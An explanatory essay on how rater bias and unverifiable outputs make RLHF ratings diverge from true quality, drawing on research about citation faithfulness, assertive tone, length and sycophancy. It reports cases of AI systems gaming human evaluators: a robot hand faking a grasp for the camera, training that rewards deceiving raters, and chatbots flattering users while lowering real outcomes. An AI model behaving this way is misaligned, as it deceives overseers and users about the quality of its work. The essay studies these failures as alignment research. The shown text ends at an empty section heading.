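# Why human ratings misstate what an AI output is worth: rater bias and outputs that raters cannot evaluate

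## What human ratings stand in for

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems to produce outputs that people prefer. Developers use it and several related methods to shape chatbots and other language models because nobody can write a set of rules for what makes an answer helpful or a summary good, while most people can compare two answers and pick one. Developers use these opinions as a stand-in for the quality of the output, and when the two differ, training favours the output that people rate highly over the one that is better. Ratings go wrong mainly because people systematically misjudge evidence in front of them and because they have to judge outputs whose worth they cannot determine from what they see.

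### From comparisons to a trained system

*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) credits a 2017 paper by Paul Christiano and colleagues with popularising the method in its present form. It starts with a language model trained on a large body of text and usually also trained to imitate answers written by people. Models produce two responses to the same prompt, and a human rater picks the better one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example from a public dataset. Asked who the South African president is, one model answered Jacob Zuma, while another answered Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions can change. The rater preferred the Ramaphosa answer. Comparing answers is easier than writing an ideal one, and it also works for qualities such as tone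 or politeness, where there is no single correct answer to copy.

People cannot read everything a system produces during training, so developers build a second model, called the reward model, to score responses in their place. It is often a language model whose last layer has been replaced by one that outputs a single number, the response's score. Developers train it to give scores that make the raters' recorded choices as probable as possible. During reinforcement learning, the system writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. Developers commonly subtract from the score a penalty that grows as the system drifts away from its starting version, because optimisation without this penalty tends to exploit weaknesses in the reward model.

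Some newer variants replace the human rater with an AI judge, or reward answers that a program can verify. Human ratings matter most for outputs that no program can check.

### The choice model

Choices are not scores, and getting from one to the other takes an assumption about how people choose. The standard assumption is this:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(beta × (H(A) − H(B)))

H(A) is the human-estimated utility of output A, or how good the rater judges A to be. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), turns any number z into a probability, with zero becoming one half. Beta sets how consistently the rater picks the output they judge better. At beta = 0 the choice is a coin flip, and it approaches certainty as beta grows. If a rater judges A to be one point better than B, they pick A about 73% of the time with beta = 1 and about 95% of the time with beta = 3.

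The usual form of the model sets beta to 1. Choices alone cannot determine its value, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that estimating it requires a separate reward function for calibration. A careful rater who sees a small difference can make the same choices as a careless rater who sees a large one. The scores also have no fixed zero. Adding ten points to every output's score leaves every probability unchanged, so comparisons reveal only the differences between scores.

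Most presentations of this formula use a "reward" in place of H. They assume that the rater's reward is what we should want, and so treat departures from it as noise. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, object that a fixed beta treats all such departures as uniform and random, when cognitive biases make people depart in particular directions. A tired rater gets some comparisons wrong in either direction, while a rater biased towards confident prose gets them wrong in its favour. No positive value of beta can represent this bias, because multiplying a difference by a positive number never changes its sign.

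Adjusting beta still helps somewhat. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) reports that modelling the rater as noisy, with a fitted beta, approximates many known biases well enough to improve the inferred reward, and that overestimating beta is especially harmful. The gain comes from trusting the ratings less. Horter and colleagues lower beta for individual comparisons where a language model indicates that bias may have driven the choice, but this requires evidence of bias from outside the ratings. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) calls for richer models of human judgement instead.

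### Rating error, and a research summary as the example

The true utility of an output, U, is how good it is by the standard the training was meant to serve. Rating error is the human rating, H, minus U, so it is positive when the rater overestimates the output.

Suppose a system writes research summaries, each a page or two on what studies of some question have found, with citations. A rater can tell from reading a summary whether the writing is clear and the tone suits the subject. To tell whether it reports its sources faithfully, the rater would have to open them and compare claim by claim. If a summary is worth 5 on a ten-point scale because it reverses one study's result, and a rater who enjoyed the prose but didn't open the sources gives it 8, the rating error is +3.

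Real systems give raters plenty of occasion for this. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, had 14 language models write cited research reports and then retrieved the cited pages. For the leading commercial models, more than 94% of links worked and more than 80% led to a page on the right topic, which is about as far as a quick check goes. The cited page supported the specific claim only 39 to 77% of the time. The team also varied how much searching two of the models could do. As the limit rose from 2 to 150 tool calls, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6, while working links and topical relevance both stayed above 92%. The hidden quality collapsed and the visible ones barely moved. (The judge of support was itself a language model, which the team calibrated by reviewing 50 to 100 of its verdicts.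 It also counted a claim as unsupported when the page was merely silent or unclear, so these are not rates of falsehood.)

The mistakes can enter well before the final report is written. Systems of this kind pass material between several AI agents that search, take notes and write. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) compared each agent's sentences with that agent's inputs in three leading open-source systems. In one of them, Nvidia's AI-Q, the agent that writes research notes made a mistake in 71% of the sampled sentences, by dropping citations or stating things its inputs did not support. Not all of those notes reach the final report, and its readers do not see the notes themselves.

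The wording that readers see can still affect how much they trust a text. In *LLM or Human?*, Akpinar, Avula and colleagues (2026) asked 69 people with a background in machine learning to rate abstracts of papers in that field. Some abstracts were the originals, some were AI rewrites, and some were written by an AI model from the full paper. The readers could not reliably tell which was which. They rated the rewrites best for clarity, conciseness and trustworthiness, and the wholly AI-written abstracts worst. The model that did the rewriting had only the title and the original abstract, so it had no new evidence about the research to add, and the extra trust must have come from the wording.

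### Three gaps between worth and behaviour

Training on human ratings can fail to produce valuable outputs for three reasons. The rater can misjudge the output, which is the gap between U and H. The reward model can mispredict the rating, since it has learned from a limited number of comparisons and has to extrapolate to outputs unlike any of them. And the trained system can fail to produce outputs the reward model scores highly, for instance because training stopped early or left habits that scored well on the training prompts but badly elsewhere. Casper and colleagues group the known problems of RLHF in much the same way, into problems with the feedback, the reward model and the trained system.

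Rater bias and outputs that raters cannot evaluate both contribute to the gap between U and H. More comparisons and a larger reward model bring the predicted rating closer to the actual one, but they do not narrow this gap. In the example above, a perfect reward model gives the summary an 8 even though it is worth 5. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) considers the opposite case, in which people answer every question about their values reliably and accurately. The only uncertainties left would then be in the machine learning, and if the learning worked, the model of human values would improve as data came in.

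### Random and patterned error

Averaging the ratings of many people reduces random error, because individual mistakes in opposite directions tend to cancel out. It does not remove a bias that all the raters share, so even a large group can be wrong.

In a hypothetical example, raters score two summaries of the same studies. The plain one is faithful but a little dry, and is worth 7. The polished one is well written but overstates the findings, and is worth 6. Individual ratings scatter around those values with a standard deviation of 2 points. The average of n independent ratings has a standard deviation of only 2/√n, which is 0.4 points for 25 ratings and 0.2 for 100, so the averages approach 7 and 6 as ratings are added. But if every rater also gives the polished summary 1.5 points too many because of its prose, its average approaches 7.5 and it wrongly ranks first. If the scatter follows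 a normal curve, the chance that the plain summary gets the higher average is as follows.

| Ratings per summary | Random error only | Random error, plus 1.5 points for polish |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64% | 43% |
| 25 | 96% | 19% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 4% |

With the bonus for polish, collecting more ratings makes the wrong verdict more certain.

In *Provable Benefits of Policy Learning from Human Preferences in Contextual Bandit Problems*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2023) discuss a widely used model in which a rating is the true reward plus a bias plus noise that averages zero. If the bias is large enough to reverse the expected order of two options, no number of ratings will identify the better one. They think this is too pessimistic about real raters, who they believe should still recognise the best option on average, so they propose a bias that distorts the scale but keeps the order. In their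 example, an opinionated rater's average score is the square of the true value, so 0.5 becomes 0.25 and 0.9 becomes 0.81. Because the order is preserved, enough of these ratings will identify the best option.

Whether their optimism is warranted depends on what the rater responds to. A harsh marker who perceives the quality itself will still rank summaries correctly, but one who responds to polish cannot be relied on to do so, because polish and faithfulness can vary separately. The size of a rating error is therefore a poor guide to the harm it does. Errors do harm when they differ from one output to the next, whereas giving every summary 1.5 points too many would leave comparisons between summaries unchanged.

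Averaging also needs the raters' errors to be independent, and Casper and colleagues point out that mistakes can be correlated across raters. Ten more people with the same instructions and the same few minutes per summary may well be taken in by the same things. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on the dangers of advanced AI, describes rater mistakes as "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors", in a passage that the dialogue *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings* takes as its starting point. A rule such as "add 1.5 for polish" is compact in this sense and improves the prediction of ratings, so a reward model is likely to learn it, and a better reward model will learn it more exactly.

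### What "true utility" can mean

The arithmetic above took U as given. In practice somebody has to say what fixes it, and there are at least three candidates.

One thing a rating can stand in for is what the same person would say after full reflection. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* defines the right answer as the one a person would give if they had their biases pointed out, had access to all the knowledge in the world and could think for as long as they liked. Philosophers call this "reflective equilibrium". It keeps the standard tied to the person the system is supposed to serve, but nobody can observe it, and the same article warns that real people may not have a tidy rational self underneath the error-prone one. People would also still disagree after reflection. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that some ratings express no stable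 preference at all. If so, reflection may have nothing definite to uncover in those cases.

Human ratings may also stand in for whatever experts or checks establish. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, used this standard when they compared 4,900 AI summaries of scientific texts with the originals. They looked for conclusions that were broader than those in the original, such as a past-tense result about the people in one study restated as a present-tense claim about people in general. The odds of containing a broad generalisation were nearly five times as high for the tested chatbots' summaries of medical articles as for expert-written summaries of the same articles. Peters and Chin-Yee judged the summaries against the original texts and did not assess whether the originals' own conclusions were justified.

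U may instead depend on what happens when somebody uses the output. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a simulated shop in which a chatbot advises a customer played by a language model. Utility is 0 if the customer buys nothing and −1 if the purchase lacks the feature the customer needed. Otherwise it is the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid, so a customer who pays $1,000 when a suitable product was available for $800 gets 0.8. The customer separately rates their satisfaction at the end of the conversation. When the researchers trained the chatbot on these immediate judgements, satisfaction rose while utility fell below zero.

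The choice between these readings changes what counts as an error. Suppose a summary reports a clinical trial faithfully, a rater gives it a 9, and the trial later turns out to have been botched. The rater was right if the summary is judged by its fidelity to the source. If it is judged by its use, the rater overestimated it, because it may have led doctors to a useless treatment. A rater who knew everything would presumably mark it down on reflection, unless they had only wanted an account of the literature as it stood. Now suppose a reader learns that a summary has inflated "helped most patients in this trial" into "works", and still prefers the short version after thinking it over at length. That preference is clearly an error by the standard of the source, but not by the standard of reflection.

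For judging whether a research summary is faithful, checking it against its sources is the most workable of the three, because someone can do it without waiting for consequences or settling what an idealised reader would want. The check still takes effort, and people can disagree about the result. Hirsch and colleagues had pairs of graduate students classify 50 sentences from AI-written reports by whether and how they were wrong, with the relevant inputs in front of them. The pairs' chance-corrected agreement was 0.71, where 1 would be perfect, and a third student settled the disagreements.

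## Misjudging the evidence and lacking the evidence

Checking a summary against its sources can show that a rater gave it an 8 when it deserved a 5, but not why. The rater may have given too much weight to good prose, or the summary may have reversed a source's result in a way that even an excellent judge couldn't detect from the summary alone. Raters can learn to discount polish, but training won't help them find a mistake that is visible only in the sources.

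### Splitting the error

Let O be everything the rater has to go on: the output, any sources they opened, and what they already knew about the subject and the system. Let H* be the rating that an ideal reasoner would give from O alone. This reasoner considers every output that would have looked the same to the rater and takes their average worth, counting likelier ones for more. The rating error then splits as follows:

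H − U = (H − H*) + (H* − U)

The difference H − H* is the rating bias. The rater and the ideal reasoner have the same evidence, so any disagreement must come from how the rater used it. The difference H* − U is the evaluation limit, the error that remains when somebody uses the available evidence as well as possible. (A single rating also contains random error. H here is the average of many ratings on the same evidence, in which random error mostly cancels.)

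Suppose all of a system's summaries read equally well. Six in ten are faithful and worth 8, four in ten reverse a result and are worth 5, and the text doesn't show which are which. An ideal reasoner who knows these proportions rates every summary 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 5 = 6.8. The actual rater treats good prose as a sign of careful work and rates every summary 8.

| | Faithful summary | Summary with a reversed result |
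|---|---|---|
| True utility, U | 8 | 5 |
| Rating, H | 8 | 8 |
| Ideal reasoner's rating, H* | 6.8 | 6.8 |
| Rating bias, H − H* | +1.2 | +1.2 |
| Evaluation limit, H* − U | −1.2 | +1.8 |
| Rating error, H − U | 0 | +3 |

The faithful summary gets the rating it deserves only because the rater's bias happens to offset the limit on what the rater can evaluate. Kubsch (2026), in *AI as a Partner in Learning about, Doing, and Engaging with Science*, also judges readers of AI answers by how they use what they know. A reader is well calibrated if they trust a false claim that nothing they know casts doubt on, but badly calibrated if they trust a true claim because it sounded confident. We therefore can't tell whether a rater is biased just from whether a rating is correct.

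Research on forecasting makes a similar distinction. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021), in *Bias, Information, Noise*, illustrate it with a researcher who tosses a fair coin twice while forecasters estimate the chance of two heads. A forecaster who has seen neither toss should say 0.25. One who has seen only the first should say 0 after tails and 0.5 after heads. The 0.5 is always off, because the second toss will either produce two heads or rule them out. Over many rounds, though, these forecasts average 0.25, which is how often two heads come up, so the missing evidence causes errors in individual forecasts without shifting their average. If the forecaster wrongly believes that the coin lands heads 60% of the time, the forecasts become 0 and 0.6, and this misjudgment raises their average to 0.3.

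Using their model, Satopää and colleagues attributed most of the benefit of three different interventions in a four-year forecasting tournament to less random error. One of the three was training meant to reduce bias, so the purpose of a remedy is a poor guide to which part of the error it removes. They also consider it hard, and arguably impossible, to separate bias from random error in forecasts of a single event. A single rating presents the same problem, because almost any mixture of causes could lead a rater to give an 8 to a summary worth 5.

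### When the evaluation limit averages out

Across ten of the summaries above, the evaluation limits add up to 6 × (−1.2) + 4 × 1.8 = 0. This is no accident of the numbers. H* is the expected worth of an output given the evidence, written E[U | O]. Averaging it over all the evidence that might turn up gives back the overall expected worth, by what mathematicians call the law of total expectation:

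E[H*] = E[E[U | O]] = E[U], so E[H* − U] = 0

An ideal reasoner's overestimates and underestimates cancel out even within each group of outputs that look alike to it. Some outputs in the group are better than they look and others are worse, and the reasoner rates them all at their average value.

All of these averages run over the outputs that the ideal reasoner expects, and the system may produce different ones. Let P describe the expected outputs and Q the actual ones, and let o stand for one particular appearance that an output can have. The average evaluation limit is then:

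average of (H* − U) = sum over all o of Q(o) × (E_P[U | o] − E_Q[U | o])

For each appearance, this average takes what the reasoner expects such outputs to be worth, subtracts what they are actually worth, and weights the difference by how often that appearance occurs. The average stays at zero if a system starts writing polished summaries more often, provided that those summaries are worth as much as before. It rises above zero when outputs look the same but are worth less. If the share of faithful summaries falls from six in ten to two in ten and all the summaries still read well, their average worth drops to 5.6. A reasoner who has not heard of the change still rates them 6.8, and so overrates them by 1.2 points on average without having misjudged anything on the page.

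Onweller and colleagues produced such a change when they let GPT-5.4 search more. The share of supported claims fell by 62 percentage points, while the links still looked sound. A reader who had learned from the earlier reports what share to expect, and who did not know about the extra searching, would have overestimated the share by that much.

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models a person who sees only part of what an AI system does, forms a belief about what happened, and rates the outcome they expect under that belief. An appendix shows that the average rating equals the average true worth if this person also knows exactly how the system chooses its actions and how its environment responds, and reasons perfectly from the observations. The paper calls these assumptions unrealistic.

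For each possible observation, the proof multiplies the probability the rater gives to each course of events behind it by how often the system produces that observation. Adding these products across observations gives the weight of each course of events. If the rater's probabilities are correct, each weight equals how often that course of events actually occurs, so the weighted total of true worth is its plain average. The rater could even calculate the system's average performance directly, without observing anything.

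This guarantee is weaker than it sounds, because a rater with no observations would give every output of that system the same rating, and RLHF depends on raters choosing between outputs. Scott Emmons, who co-wrote the paper, gave a similar example in a podcast interview with Daniel Filan, *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons* (2024). A robot goes into a room that has no camera. The person outside may have perfectly calibrated expectations about what it does there, but cannot give good feedback on it without seeing it.

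Knowing the system in advance is also harder than knowing most facts, because the ratings help shape the system. In Filan's example, if raters think there is an 80% chance that a robot is deceiving them, training will push it towards displays of good behaviour that take effort. If they put the chance at 1%, training will reward deception, and the trained robot will deceive. To be right, raters have to find a belief that produces a robot matching it, while training is still going on.

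So H* depends on what the rater could reasonably have expected of the system, and the same rating can reflect either bias or an evaluation limit. A rater who knows that a system was trained at length on human approval has a reason to be wary of its polish, and ignoring that reason counts as bias. If nobody told the rater about the training, even an ideal reasoner in their place might trust the polish, in which case the error is an evaluation limit.

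### Two questions about a rating

In the model Lang and colleagues use, the rater's "belief" covers both sources of error. Emmons told Filan that the word refers both to how well the person interprets the evidence they observe and to how much evidence their observations give them. The paper did not need to separate the two, because training responds to the total error, and Lang and colleagues prove what goes wrong without assuming that the rater's beliefs are rational.

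Anyone who wants better ratings needs to distinguish misjudged evidence from missing evidence. Experimenters can partly test whether a better reasoner with the same evidence would give a different rating, and whether the same rater would give a different rating with full evidence. These tests approximate consulting an ideal reasoner, which nobody can do.

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) sets a target for human feedback that addresses both problems. The feedback should be as good as the rater could give if they understood all the reasons behind the system's output and had unlimited ability to reflect on the correct decision. The same document observes that hiding information from a human judge in an experiment does not impair the judge's reasoning. Such an experiment deliberately limits what the judge can evaluate, but it does not reproduce other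 advantages that a very capable AI system might have over its judge, such as better reasoning or greater persuasiveness.

The answers to the two questions need not add up to the rating error, because giving a rater more evidence can also change how well they reason. Take the summary with the reversed result again:

| | Text only | Text and sources |
|---|---|---|
| Actual rater | 8 | depends on the rater |
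| Ideal reasoner | 6.8 | 5 |

One rater reads the sources carefully, finds the reversal and lowers the rating to 5.5. The sources removed 2.5 points of error, more than the evaluation limit of 1.8, because they also reduced the bias. This rater no longer had to guess at faithfulness from the prose. Another rater notices that all the citations lead to real papers, is impressed, and raises the rating to 8.5. The sources increased this rater's error, even though the mistake was impossible to find without them. The formula avoids this ambiguity by first comparing the rater with the ideal reasoner on the evidence the rater had, and then adding the rest of the evidence.

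In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) found an interaction of this sort among real raters. They asked online workers to judge whether sentences written by Google's Gemini models were accurate. All the workers could search the web, and some also had help from an AI fact-checker. On the 280 sentences for which the fact-checker's confidence was lowest, workers without its help were right 69.3% of the time. Seeing the fact-checker's search results and selected passages raised accuracy to 73.3%.

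Also showing workers the fact-checker's reasoning and verdict did not significantly improve their accuracy over having no help. When the verdict was right, workers who saw it reached 86%, against 71.3% without help. When it was wrong, they did worse than they would have without help. A verdict is evidence, and an ideal reasoner would not do worse on average for seeing it, because they would give it only the weight it deserved. These verdicts deserved little weight, since the fact-checker was right only about 60% of the time on these sentences. The workers gave them too much, so the extra evidence made bias possible.

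The effect also depended on the raters' skill. By a later round, the same pool of workers had more practice, and their unaided accuracy on the full set of 1,918 sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. The passages that had helped before now made no measurable difference on the difficult sentences, and the version with verdicts and confidence scores lowered accuracy. Perhaps the practised workers had become better at finding such passages themselves, in which case practice had given them more evidence as well as more skill in using it.

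### Facts in plain view

The definitions have a problem when everything relevant is visible. In chess, both players see all the pieces, and the rules and the position determine whether White can force a win. A reasoner with no limits would follow every possible continuation to its end and know the answer. H* would then equal U for every position, so chess would have no evaluation limit and all of a beginner's errors would count as bias. That is an odd way to describe a beginner who has made sensible use of everything they could work out.

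Emmons proposed a way round this. The possible continuations form a tree that branches with every move. If an AI system can search ten times as much of the tree as a person can, then the value of a position that only the AI system reaches is, in effect, an observation that the person lacks. Emmons added that the paper offers no precise account of limited reasoning, so this is only a suggestion. Under this proposal, O includes only the facts that the rater can work out with the skill and time available. The ideal reasoner then weighs these facts perfectly but can't calculate more of them than the rater can. Such a reasoner can still be right on average. For example, someone who knows that White wins 60% of positions of a certain type can rate them all at 60% without knowing the outcome of any of them.

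Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, distinguish two obstacles. A person may be unable to see everything the system did, or may see all of it but be unable to judge it, as when a system attempts to prove a mathematical conjecture and the reader is not competent to say whether the proof is correct. Both count as evaluation limits here, but they call for different help, since a longer excerpt solves the problem of access but doesn't help a reader who cannot follow the mathematics.

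A drawback of Emmons's suggestion is that the boundary between a bias and an evaluation limit depends on the rater. A grandmaster who overlooks a win in two moves because the position looks peaceful has misjudged facts they could easily have worked out, but the same oversight by a beginner may be an evaluation limit. There is also no sharp line between a step that a person cannot follow and one that they would follow if prompted to try. Somebody has to decide how much skill and effort to expect from a given panel of raters before calling an error a bias.

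### The robot hand

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a case in which evaluators lacked the evidence to judge a system's behavior correctly. They compared short video clips of a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object. The robot learned to hold its hand between the object and the camera, which looked like a grasp on video. The developers dealt with this by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge.

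The task was within human ability, and a view from the side would probably have shown whether the hand had grasped the object. A flat picture from a single camera leaves out most information about depth, so a hand hovering in front of the object can look almost the same as a grasp. The success of the white lines suggests that the same people judged better with more evidence, but it doesn't show whether a better observer would have done better with the original clips. The size or movement of the hand may have offered clues, and an evaluator who knew that the robot was learning from their approval had some reason to distrust an ambiguous picture. Measuring the bias would have required showing the unaltered clips to more careful observers.

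Lang and Forré use this case to argue that feedback can be sound even when the belief behind it is false. The evaluators approved of grasping, which the developers wanted, and were mistaken only about whether it had happened. In Lang and Forré's model, a person's rating is a sum over features of the system's behaviour, each weighted by how strongly the person believes it is present and how much they value it.

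The research summary fits the same scheme. If its worth is 0.4 times its clarity plus 0.6 times its faithfulness, then with clarity at 8 and faithfulness at 3 it is worth 3.2 + 1.8 = 5. A rater who believes that faithfulness is also 8 arrives at 3.2 + 4.8 = 8. The rater uses the right weights and adds correctly, so the 3-point error comes entirely from the false belief about faithfulness.

If the training process accounted for that belief, it could treat the 8 as the score for a faithful summary, and the system could learn that faithfulness is good. Lang and Forré concede that nobody can specify a real person's beliefs exactly, and they look for conditions under which a rougher model would be enough. Their approach would correct what the system learns from the rating, whether the rater's false belief came from lacking the evidence or from misreading it.

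### Checks that cost too much

Often the missing evidence is available but takes a long time to examine. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, argues in *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem* (2024) that discussions of how to oversee AI focus too much on actions that people could never understand. In what Shlegeris considers the more central case, an AI system takes a great many actions, and people could understand any one of them given enough time but cannot spend that long on all of them. Developers therefore have to limit the time spent on each action, and that limit determines how subtle a fault they will catch.

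In an example from the discussion under the essay, an AI system submits a change to a program. To tell whether the change is good or introduces a security hole, a reviewer may need to study parts of the existing code, the tests the system added and the record of its work, but does not need to know what the best possible change would have been.

At three minutes per citation, fully checking a research summary with 20 citations takes an hour. A rater with six minutes can check only two, so if one citation is wrong and the rater picks at random, they will find it one time in ten. A hundred hours of work is enough for 1,000 quick ratings or 100 thorough ones. Averaging the quick ratings removes most of the random error, but not the error that comes from every rater leaving most citations unchecked. Shlegeris thinks that future developers might do best with far fewer and far more expensive judgements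 than they use today, if larger models turn out to need fewer of them to learn from.

Under the definition above, an evaluation limit remains when a check is too expensive to run, because O contains only what the rater saw. The limit is therefore a matter of degree, and more money can reduce it. The definition is awkward when a rater uses the available time badly. Suppose a summary contains one startling claim and the rater spends all six minutes rereading the introduction. An ideal reasoner with the same evidence could do no better, but one with the same six minutes would have opened that claim's source. The resulting error counts as an evaluation limit because the rater never saw the source, even though advice on what to check might remove the error at no extra cost.

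### Confident wording in place of a check

Raters who cannot check a claim still have to give a rating, and they tend to rely on whatever features they can see. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* suggests that people who find it hard to evaluate an output critically, or who are too tired or indifferent to try, may treat longer outputs as better. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) reports that human evaluators of chatbot answers relied on cues such as length and the number of references. Longer answers and more references made them more satisfied even when the answer's credibility was in doubt. They sometimes rewarded features that help mistakes go unnoticed, such as fluency and apparent completeness. The number of references can be an especially poor cue. Kubsch cites a check of research proposals that a leading AI model had drafted without grounding in the literature, which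 found that 44.5% of the references were fabricated.

Raters can rely on a surface cue without being biased. Suppose that an AI system's claims are true 80% of the time when it sounds confident and 60% of the time when it sounds hesitant. An ideal reasoner who cannot check a confident claim will give it an 80% chance of being true. A rater who gives it 95% has a bias of 15 percentage points. If the claim is false, the rater is off by 95 points, of which 15 come from trusting the tone too much and 80 from being unable to check the claim.

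The usefulness of the cue can also change. Kubsch describes AI prose as fluent and confident whether or not it deserves trust, so readers can no longer rely on their usual signals. If the system in the example now sounds sure of everything and 70% of its claims are true, a rater who still says 95% is 25 points too high on average. All 25 points are bias if the rater had good reason to know that the tone no longer indicated accuracy. If the rater had no way of knowing this, an ideal reasoner in their position would still say 80%, so 15 points are bias and 10 come from the evaluation limit.

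The two sources of error combine here. If the rater could look the claim up, its tone would hardly matter. Because they cannot, their trust in confident people, which may serve them well elsewhere, determines the rating. Kubsch distinguishes how readily a reader trusts claims from how well they can tell sound claims from unsound ones, an ability that depends on what they know. A warning about confident prose can improve how readily the rater trusts claims. After a perfectly effective warning, the rater would give every claim a 70% chance of being true, which is right on average, but still could not tell which three claims in ten are false.

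## Biases in human ratings: which way they push and how hard

### Assertive wording

Raters find fewer mistakes in an answer that sounds confident. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2024), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, had language models write news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides under hidden instructions to sound either authoritative or uncertain. Some crowdworkers marked errors in each output, and others scored its overall quality from 1 to 5. The researchers also marked errors in a sample of the outputs to estimate the true error rate. The table gives the share of outputs that the crowdworkers and the researchers each marked as factually wrong, excluding refusals.

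| Tone of the output | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction about tone | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

More assertive outputs contained more factual errors, but the crowdworkers reported fewer of them. The crowdworkers marked errors more than half as often as the researchers did in cautious outputs, but less than a tenth as often in assertive ones.

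The crowdworkers had instructions to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. If a worker missed an error by not looking it up, that is an evaluation limit under the definition above. But skipped checks don't explain why workers trusted the assertive outputs most, when these were the least accurate. An ideal reasoner who knew these models would have trusted assertive outputs less. The workers may have had no reason to know that these models were less accurate when assertive, so we can't tell from the experiment how much of the gap is bias. The researchers admit that their own marks are not strictly unbiased either. They designed the experiment, and they almost certainly noticed the tone of the outputs they were marking.

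Complex language did not mislead the crowdworkers in this way. The researchers found factual errors in 18.6% of outputs in complex language and 25.0% of those in simple language. The crowdworkers found them at nearly the same rate in both, 4.4% and 5.1%.

### Length and formatting

On the website Chatbot Arena, visitors put a question to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer. The usual ranking gives each model a single strength and applies the choice formula to the difference in strength. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) extends this formula with the relative differences between the two answers in length and in their numbers of lists, headers and bold phrases. Length had the largest coefficient, at 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. If the two models are otherwise evenly matched, one unit on the normalised scale of length raises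 the chance of winning from 50% to 56%, while one unit of lists raises it to 51%.

The effect on any single vote is modest, but it changed the ranking a good deal. Controlling for style moved Grok-2-mini from 6th place to 18th and Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 10th. LMArena's later analysis, *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, also controlled for emotional tone and emojis, and estimated the length coefficient at 0.238.

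Votes like these cannot show whether people liked the length itself or the extra content. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, tried to separate the two by having a language model rewrite answers to exaggerate one feature: length, list formatting, jargon, agreement with the user or vagueness. The model then rewrote each exaggerated answer without the feature, so that both versions were rewrites. Three people compared the two versions in each pair, with 100 pairs per feature.

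Averaged over the five features, people slightly disfavoured the exaggerated version (the correlation between the feature and their choice was −0.12), while a strong reward model judging the same pairs favoured it (+0.36). In a sample of training data for such reward models, Bharadwaj and colleagues found that when only one of two answers used lists, annotators had chosen it 65.5% of the time. When only one used jargon, they had chosen it 54.4% of the time. A reward model can apparently turn a slight bias in its training data into a strong preference that people don't share, and the excess is then the model's error rather than the raters'. *From Lists to Emojis* reports that biased examples making up less than 1% of the data can introduce a significant format bias.

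The reward models' preferences about lists were close to people's own. Whether those preferences are a bias depends on what the output is for. A list probably helps a reader find one step in a set of instructions, but it may not help a reader follow an argument.

### Agreement with the user

Raters may also favour an answer because it sides with the person who asked. An AI system's tendency to give such answers is called sycophancy. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 to label 15,000 pairs of answers from a dataset by the AI company Anthropic for 23 features, such as being truthful or matching the user's beliefs, and then estimated how each feature affected which answer people preferred. With everything else equal, a single feature changed the probability that people preferred an answer by at most about 6 percentage points.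 Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always the strongest. Truthfulness also made people more likely to prefer an answer.

That estimate averages over users who were right and users who were wrong, and a rater who prefers agreement with a correct claim has made no mistake. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) separates these cases in three datasets. HH-RLHF, the source of Sharma and colleagues' pairs, contains the choices of crowdworkers who were asked to judge as if they had written the requests. Chatbot Arena contains votes from actual users, and Community Alignment contains the choices of annotators in five countries. A language model graded how far each answer endorsed the user's claim and whether the claim was valid. On 299 test items, its grades matched the majority label from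 human labellers 92% of the time.

The table shows how often people preferred the more agreeable of two answers minus how often they preferred the less agreeable one, in percentage points.

| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested moral or interpersonal claims | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
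| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Much of the preference for agreement is for answers that agree with valid views. The worrying figure is the 23.4 for Chatbot Arena, where users strongly preferred answers that endorsed their invalid views on moral or personal matters. Annotators for Community Alignment slightly preferred answers that didn't endorse such views.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) suggests this may be because people like to see their own views confirmed, which would make the bias strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, as on Chatbot Arena. The three datasets differ in many other ways, including the questions, models and instructions, so comparing them is a weak test of this explanation. The comparison does suggest that an estimate of how much one group of raters likes agreement will not carry over to another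 group.

### Severity, centrality and halo

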